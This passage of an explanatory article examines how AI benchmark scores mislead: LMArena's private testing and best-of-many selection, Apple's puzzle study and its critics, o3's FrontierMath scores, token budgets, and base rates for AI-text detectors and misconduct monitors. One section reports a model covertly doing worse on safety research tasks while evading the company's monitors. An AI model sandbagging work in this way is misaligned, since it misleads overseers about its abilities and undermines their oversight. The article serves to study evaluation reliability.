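It is also easy to read too much into the 32nd place, because ranks are less certain than scores and, as The Decoder noted, the differences in score were often marginal. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reported that the model had "ranked poorly". On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the released model stood 15th of 101 at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but its position on the index is no reason to think the model was as weak as the headlines suggested.

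### The 27 private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out at the end of that month. Several of its researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the Arena, and they disclose this. To find out how many unreleased models each company was testing, the researchers collected 5,864 contests on the site from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 64 private models to ten organisations, none of them a university. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The counts rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which can be wrong, and the period covers the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had more reason than usual to test.

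Singh and colleagues object mainly to selective disclosure. Companies received the results of these tests privately, and the public saw only the scores of the models that were released. The researchers didn't see the private scores either. They established that Meta could have picked the highest scorer of 27 variants, but nobody outside the company has shown that it did.

They also found that companies had very unequal access to the Arena's data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 downloadable models from many developers shared 29.7%. On one day, a single Google model appeared in 34% of the contests sampled. The highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. (These are the highest values over many days and models, from samples of 100 to about 200 contests a day, so picking the best of many raises them as well. It can't explain a tenfold gap.)

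The data are useful because the same questions recur. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To see what a company could gain from training on the data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. The Arena examples improved results on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site, where the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Meta model. They did not raise scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

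### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1400, and each copy gets 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. The share of votes a copy wins has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6.3 points.

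Some copies will score above 1400 and others below, and across all 27 the errors roughly cancel out. But the company publishes only the luckiest copy's score, which will be about 1413 on average.

| Identical copies tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, 1,000 votes each | In points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
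| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Thirteen points is enough to reverse a close comparison. If a rival submits one model once, and that model has a true rating of 1410, the worse model will on average appear 3 points better.

The published margin of error doesn't account for picking the best of many tries, because the usual calculation assumes a single try. The 95% interval lies entirely above the true rating 2.5% of the time for one copy, but about half the time for the best of 27 copies.

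New votes pull the score back toward the true 1400 because the visitors who cast them know nothing about the earlier, lucky votes. If the winning copy had an excess of 13 points after 3,000 votes, the excess would fall to about 6 points after 6,000 votes in total and about 1 point after 30,000. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess at once, but the margin of error would be wider.

In practice, companies test versions that differ, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 versions vary around 1400 with a standard deviation of 20 points. The top score will average about 1442. About 38 of the 42 extra points are real, because the company has found a better version. The other 4 or so are luck and will disappear when the version is scored on fresh votes.

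Much of the dispute that followed is about how much to count as bias. Singh and colleagues count the whole 42, since a competitor with one try would get an average version, while the Arena counts only the 4.

### What two submitted models showed

Cohere's researchers also tried the strategy. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so chance can easily explain a 17-point gap. LMArena later made this point as an objection, but the strategy relies on such chance differences. A company that is allowed to keep the 1069 and discard the 1052 gains four places without improving its model.

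Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin of error on that difference is about 34 points, so the 38-point gap is probably not just luck. However, the researchers describe the two figures as "the extreme ends" of the scores obtained, and if they chose them for that reason, the gap is also somewhat inflated.

### The Arena's reply

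The original paper included a graph in which testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that this number came from a simulation and was unrelated to the Arena. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, with a width chosen by the researchers.

The objection is correct. Picking the best of 10 versions adds 100 points only if the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. The paper's later text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 27, though one of its summaries still has the old figure. Nobody has measured how much the scores of Meta's 27 versions varied, so both results depend on an assumed standard deviation.

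LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. For identical copies under the same conditions, the paper's appendix gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates for small numbers. The table above gives 14. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone therefore differ by only a few points. A reader who attributed the 100 points to luck would expect a model to win 64% of votes against an equally good one, while LMArena's estimate implies 51.6%.

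The reply disputes several other claims, with mixed success:

- **Open models.** LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for models with downloadable files but more restrictive licences gives 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about what "open" means.
- **A secret policy.** LMArena pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quoted them that April. The quoted passage doesn't mention testing many versions at once, and LMArena promised to state that explicitly in future.
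- **Favouritism.** Any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That comparison leaves out Meta and Google.
- **Training on Arena data.** The paper's "112%" gain is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged those answers and no people had voted. The experiment does suggest an advantage, but it can't show how many rating points a company would gain.

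LMArena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means that more visitors prefer the model. Llama 4's experimental version was better in that sense, but a customer who wanted accurate answers more than friendly ones had no reason to care about that.

LMArena's reply didn't say how many versions each company had tested or how the unpublished ones had scored. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for both figures to appear beside any model in first place. Without them, outsiders can't calculate how much selection raised a particular score. The critics showed that publishing the best of many versions was widespread and pushes scores upwards, and LMArena showed that luck adds only a few points, which fade. Neither measured how much selection had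 raised any company's published rating.

### What has changed since

In September 2025 the site began to mark some scores as "preliminary", according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The mark applies to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, and stays until the model has enough fresh votes. This is broader than the original promise, which covered only companies that tested more than ten versions in parallel. But the promise specified 2,000 fresh votes, and the current rules give no number. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a model with 3,000 of them would still have 60% of the excess after 2,000 new votes.

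In July 2026 Arena went further for one model and recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but counting only later votes is the most thorough way to remove any excess that earlier testing added to a score.

Another change addresses the Llama 4 problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a model scored before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the released version.

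Arena still allows private testing. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can test several versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version partway through. The policy sets no fixed limit on how many versions a company tests and doesn't require anyone to disclose the number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

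Even full disclosure would not remove the effect from the top of a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the top model has probably had some good luck, and the bottom model some bad luck, even if every company submits only one model, once. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. To compensate, the paper proposes lowering the top scores and raising the bottom ones. It also proposes grouping models into tiers.

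### Launch charts and the choice of benchmarks

A company can also test one model on many benchmarks and show only the best results. Suppose its model is exactly as good as a rival's on each of 20 benchmarks, so luck alone decides which model scores higher. The company's model will win on at least five benchmarks more than 99% of the time, so the company can publish a chart showing only five wins. If the standard error of the score gap on each benchmark is 2 points, the model's lead in its five best results will average about 2.4 points.

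Choosing which competitors to include has a similar effect. In the Llama 4 launch post, Meta announced that its largest model, Behemoth, had beaten Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, confirmed those wins and added that Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's omission of these three was defensible because it presented Behemoth as a leader among "non-reasoning models", whereas they work through problems at length before answering. But a reader who saw only the beaten rivals could easily conclude that Behemoth was the best model available.

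In the same post, Meta advertised that the smaller Llama 4 Scout could handle 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once. Part of its evidence was a test in which the model has to find a planted passage in a very long text. The website Fiction.live tested whether models could follow characters and events through long stories. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, 1.2% of the advertised length, Scout got 15.6% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%.

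## Apple's puzzle study: inability or an inadequate test

A badly designed test can make a model look weaker than it is, just as launch charts that show only the best results make it look stronger. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models failed completely on logic puzzles beyond a certain size. Some news sites took this as proof that AI cannot reason. Critics blamed the test, and they were right about some of the puzzles, but their objections did not account for the main result.

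### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles because they can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

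The researchers mainly tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The models had no tools and had to list every move. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed with nine. Most models failed River Crossing from three pairs onwards, although three pairs need only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

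A score of 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13% by the Wilson method. But the models also scored about zero on the larger puzzles, so bad luck can't explain the collapse.

Two headlines went further than the paper's findings. BGR ran *Breakthrough Apple study shows advanced reasoning AI doesn’t actually reason at all* (2025), and The Irish Times ran *Don’t be fooled* (2025), which continued "AI is a long way from being able to think for itself". Both articles listed Google's Gemini among the models concerned, but the paper has no results for it. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) stayed closer to the findings.

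The study tested a handful of models on four puzzles, without tools, and the models solved many of the smaller versions. Shojaee and colleagues call the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but they also suggest that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The broad reading in the headlines therefore has some basis in the paper.

### Checking the critics' objections

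The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later called the paper a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this to dismiss it in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of its objections could still be valid, though, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the puzzle sizes central to two of them.

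One objection is that the answers were too long to fit. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the list of moves alone would need this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The limit therefore made 13 disks impossible, but the models were already failing at eight or nine. Lawsen concedes this and argues that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 100 of the 1,023 that ten disks require. Their revised paper drops all sizes above 12 disks.

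The objection about River Crossing is correct. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat has three seats, and Apple had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. The revised paper covers only puzzles with five pairs or fewer and describes the larger ones as "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities", without plainly admitting the mistake. Still, most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable, so accuracy still collapses after the correction removes some of the zero scores.

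Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high" accuracy, with the models using under 5,000 tokens. One of the models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed on much smaller puzzles in Apple's test. Lawsen gives no success counts and admits running too few trials for a proper sample.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about how a model works through a problem. They compare their test to a mathematics exam that students must do by hand. This is a reasonable defence of the study, but it doesn't justify the headlines, because a student who makes mistakes in long calculations by hand may still understand the mathematics.

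### How small errors can look like a collapse

Since one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, the chance of success falls as the number of moves grows. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all *m* moves right is *p* to the power *m*. The table shows the result for two invented models.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
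|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The first model seems to collapse between five and nine disks, but it is just as good at each move throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula doesn't fit real models well, because their errors are related. They proposed one in which small inaccuracies build up inside the model until they cause a wrong answer. Under this formula, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks, then falls as tasks get longer. They tested it with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely in one case. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

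It would also explain one of Apple's most surprising findings, that the models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the full solution procedure. Knowing the procedure does not help much if the weakness lies in carrying out hundreds of steps without a slip. Apple ruled out one source of slips by showing that the collapse remained after it switched off the random element in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. But a model can make small errors without randomness.

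However, occasional mistakes adding up over many moves can't explain the failures on River Crossing. A model that got 99% of moves right would complete 11 moves without a mistake about 90% of the time, but the models Apple tested typically went wrong around the fourth move. Those failures are better evidence that these models had a real weakness in handling the puzzle's rules.

### What later tests found

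*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and two seats, the puzzle on which most of the models Apple tested failed. So not all reasoning models had that weakness, even in 2025.

Gemini also reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and four seats. Four seats allow a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The hardest version had only five pairs but three seats, which shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

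On the Tower of Hanoi, the result was closer to Apple's. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks. This counts against the objection about answer length, though accumulated errors could still explain the failure, since Gemini had to get every stage right.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used a different scaffold to solve a far larger puzzle. It completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate AI agent, sampled several answers, and accepted one only when it led the others by a set number of votes. It also discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable.

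Voting is very effective against occasional slips. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and an answer must lead by four votes to win. If the attempts are independent, a wrong move wins about once in 96 million moves, even if all the wrong attempts agree. The chance of a million flawless moves is then about 99%, while without voting it is practically zero. However, this is a result for the whole system and doesn't show that the model could plan or carry out the solution alone.

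Newer models have the same weakness on at least one other task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 part of a logical formula and 32 examples, and asked for the next term. To find it, a model must first work out the effect of all the terms it already has, so the task gets longer as the formula grows.

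| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with 255 terms were server errors, so it succeeded on 88% of all requests, or 96% of the completed ones. Either way, letting both models write and run code raised their scores from almost zero to nearly perfect.

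Both sides of the Apple dispute can cite this result as support. Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond what they have seen in training, and the columns without tools fit that view. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge the language model by itself when products like ChatGPT come with tools. Whether to allow tools depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying how models reason has good grounds to remove them, but a company that wants to know whether an AI system can do a job should test the system it would actually use.

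### Why a failure tells you less than a success

If a model solves a problem, it can solve that problem under those conditions, unless it copied a leaked answer, guessed or exploited a faulty grader. A failure shows only that this attempt did not draw the ability out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fail to list the moves for ten disks, but this doesn't show that it was unable to produce a solution in some other way. Even a model that scores zero can have a large elicitation gap, which is the difference between what it did on the test and what it can do.

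Failures are still evidence, and they count for more when the testers tried hard to get a success. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the model has it, a thorough test would reveal it 90% of the time and a crude test 30% of the time. These rates are the tests' statistical power. The chance that the model has the ability falls to 9% after a failure on the thorough test, but only to 41% after a failure on the crude one.

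Apple's researchers gave the models repeated attempts, a large token budget and even the solution procedure, but accuracy on the hardest puzzles stayed at zero. That is fairly strong evidence that those models could not reliably write out long solutions by themselves. The researchers deliberately excluded tools, so the test provides almost no evidence about what the models could do with them.

### How attempts and budget move a score

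Allowing several attempts raises a score, as in Anthropic's example of the agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries. The higher score is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked, for example by checking whether a program runs.

The token budget also affects how many tasks a model solves. In 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on cybersecurity tasks at several token budgets and found that success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 1 million would have recorded all of those as failures.

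AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. If a doubling adds 3 points, for example, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million adds about 10 points, and gaining another 10 requires going to 100 million. Testers therefore have to stop somewhere, and they should report the budget they used with the score. AISI warns that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

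The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The Decoder's *UK’s AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's estimates that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubles every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. A reader who compares two growth rates needs to check that both come from the same budget.

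The models in Apple's study mostly stopped well short of their 64,000-token limit, so a higher limit alone would probably not have prevented their failures.

### FrontierMath: 25% or 10% for o3

The first published score for OpenAI's o3 was higher than a later one. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems on which the next-best model had scored 2%. On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's public release, Epoch AI reported a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, wrote that the model had "performed worse than OpenAI originally stated".

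The two scores came from different tests. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that the 25% required "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold and an earlier set of 180 problems. Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

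The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error on sets of that size is about 7 points. But nobody has published how much of the gap came from computing power, the scaffold, the choice of problems or changes to the model itself.

The 10% was the better guide for someone who planned to use the released model, while the 25% was more useful to a forecaster who wanted to know what the technology could do at high cost. Readers also had reason to be cautious about the 25%, because Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 held back. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but outsiders could not rule that out from the score.

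Both numbers soon became outdated as guides to the limits of AI in mathematics. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, as the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

### When the model holds back

The elicitation gap can come from the model as well as from the testers' choices. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research to make AI more capable.

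Someone who saw only the safety version would have put Astra's ability at 10%, which is at least 6 points too low. Even 16% may be too low, because the model may have held back there too. Running more tasks of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

OpenAI found the gap by changing how it described the work while keeping the tasks comparable. Its monitors for such behaviour mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so testers can't assume that a model is doing its best just because its predecessor did.

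## AI-text detectors: accuracy and base rates

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and misreading its score can lead to a false accusation. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism checks, four months after the detector launched (Vanderbilt University, 2023).

Turnitin claimed that its AI detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts as AI-written. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that, at that rate, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the tool worked, and cited evidence that detectors were more likely to flag writing by people whose first language isn't English.

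The 750 is a fair estimate because ChatGPT only came out on 30 November 2022, so people wrote nearly all of those papers themselves. The calculation works less well for later years because the 1% rate applies only to human-written work. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, applied it to all 148,547 pieces of work that Washington State University checked in autumn 2024 and got about 1,485 false flags. If students had used AI for a fifth of that work, the estimate would fall to about 1,188. Both figures are calculations, not counts of actual cases.

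### What recent tests found

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on ordinary text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three of them with an open-source detector on six kinds of writing, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never flagged human text as AI-written or missed AI text, and GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most about 1% of longer human texts, as The Decoder reported. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

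Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and all predated 2022.

| Type of text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI-written from a simple prompt, caught | 297 of 297 | 295 of 297 | 296 of 297 |
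| AI-written in imitation of an author, caught | 267 of 297 | 265 of 297 | 244 of 297 |

A detector with no false positives in 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.8%, by the Wilson method. Each author wrote five of the passages. If a detector always gave the same result for all five, there would be only 99 independent results, and the upper limit would be 3.7%.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. In the three years before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. These flags were presumably all false positives. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants.

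Their rates are per applicant, and each applicant had five chances of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, and its mistakes are independent, a student who writes 40 essays without AI over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

The Week's *Pangram* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that publishers were relying on Pangram to vet manuscripts, while several universities have stopped using AI detectors. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) justified the decision partly with studies from 2023 and 2024 that found detectors unreliable. Those studies are poor evidence about the best current detectors, but none of the three newer studies tested Turnitin, so they don't show that Waterloo was wrong to drop it.

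Davis also reported that a third of Washington State's hearings on alleged AI use from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence. This figure is not a false-positive rate, because it covers only cases that reached a hearing, and a finding of insufficient evidence doesn't mean that the student wrote the work.

### How many flagged people are innocent

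To find out how likely a flagged student is to be innocent, one needs the detector's error rates and the base rate, which here is the share of essays that AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table shows what happens with 10,000 essays, each by a different student. (A later section covers experiments on whether counts like these help readers.)

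| | 10% written by AI | 1% written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 9% | 52% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has so few AI-written essays that false flags outnumber correct ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula. If *b* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity (the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches) and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

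share of flagged texts that AI wrote = *bs* / ( *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f* )

With a base rate of 1%, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. The other 52% of flagged texts are human-written.

The admissions essays show the effect with real data. Before ChatGPT, there was almost no AI writing, so everyone GPTZero flagged was presumably innocent. By 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants, or 560 in every 1,000. If its error rate had stayed the same, at most 8 of those 560 flags (1.4%) were false, because it would wrongly flag only 8 people even if all 1,000 were innocent.

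### Two shares that are easy to confuse

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the detector flags. Someone deciding whether to accuse a student needs to know the share of flagged people who are innocent. In the right-hand column above, the false-positive rate is 1%, but 52% of the people flagged are innocent.

Pangram advertised a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, meaning that its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written texts. In July 2026 the moderator of an online community for romance readers took this to mean that a flagged text had "only a one in ten thousand chance" of being human-written (VeryFinePrint, 2026, *Scanning for Pangram errors*). That chance also depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. Suppose that AI wrote one text in 1,000 and the detector catches 90% of the AI-written texts. Among a million texts, it would correctly flag 900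 and wrongly flag about 100. A tenth of the flagged texts would then be human-written, 1,000 times the share that the moderator expected. If AI wrote half the texts, the moderator's figure would be nearly right.

Nicholson (2025) makes a similar argument in *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*, published on Pangram's own website. Nicholson cites the false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and concludes that a flag is far more likely to be right than wrong, without mentioning how common AI writing is. The conclusion is correct in most settings where AI use is widespread, but the false-positive rate alone doesn't establish it. Nicholson does advise teachers never to punish a student based on a flag alone.

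News reports can cause the same confusion by not saying what the denominator counts. The Week reported Pangram's claim that it misidentifies AI use in "just 1 out of 24,000 cases". A reader could easily take these to be cases in which Pangram had flagged someone. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), the company claims to flag 0.0041% of human-written text, or about 1 in 24,000, and to miss 0.34% of AI-written text. The "cases" are therefore human-written texts.

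### Why overall accuracy hides both errors

Overall accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly. If 1% of 10,000 essays are written by AI, the detector in the table correctly classifies 90 AI-written essays and 9,801 human-written ones, for an accuracy of 98.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 99%, but would catch none of the AI-written essays.

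*Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), by the linguist Emily Bender, explains that accuracy depends on the mix of texts in the test, so readers need both error rates. Bender criticises Pangram for publishing one case study that covers only missed AI text and another that covers only false positives. The second reported no false positives in 25,996 student essays, which Bender finds suspicious because perfect results often come from a faulty test or from contamination. Both possibilities are worth checking, but the zero isn't surprising in itself, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 1 in 24,000 would make no mistakes on that many essays about a third of the time.

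Accuracy can also fall sharply on text unlike the kind a detector was trained on. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC, the American consumer regulator, alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that Workado had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. The FTC later ordered the company to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

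### When the error rate comes from other people's writing

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days later, The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI. The organisers spent a month examining drafts and timestamps, found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and upheld the award, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026).

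How much the flag alone should count depends on Pangram's false-positive rate for stories like this one. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the stories in such competitions and Pangram flags 90% of those.

| False-positive rate for such stories | Share of flagged writers who are innocent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 24,000, Pangram's general claim | 0.04% |
| 2.3%, the upper limit from Epoch AI's fiction test of Pangram | 19% |
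| 10%, Originality.ai's rate in the same test | 50% |

Pangram flagged none of the 165 human-written fiction passages in that test, so the middle row gives an upper limit. The Atlantic defended its report by noting that Pangram classed all 25 previous winners as human. That is relevant, but zero flags in 25 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 13%. The drafts and timestamps are separate evidence about this writer that an error rate can't replace.

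Error rates can also change over time. Slate writer Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, worries about having "started to internalize" how a chatbot thinks. If people who read a lot of AI text begin to write like it, a false-positive rate measured on essays written before ChatGPT will be too low for essays written now.

The definition of a mistake also varies. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. An essay that a student wrote and then had AI polish sentence by sentence may therefore be correctly flagged under that definition, even if the university permits such help. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had a high false-positive rate under some other definitions of AI-generated text, and recommended building and testing detectors for a specific use.

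### A monitor for rare misconduct

AI companies also use automated monitors to look for misconduct by their own models. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions, and a monitor has the same error rates as the detector in the essay example. In a million sessions, there are 100 cases of misconduct, and the monitor catches 90. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, or 9,999 times. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

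For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless sessions.

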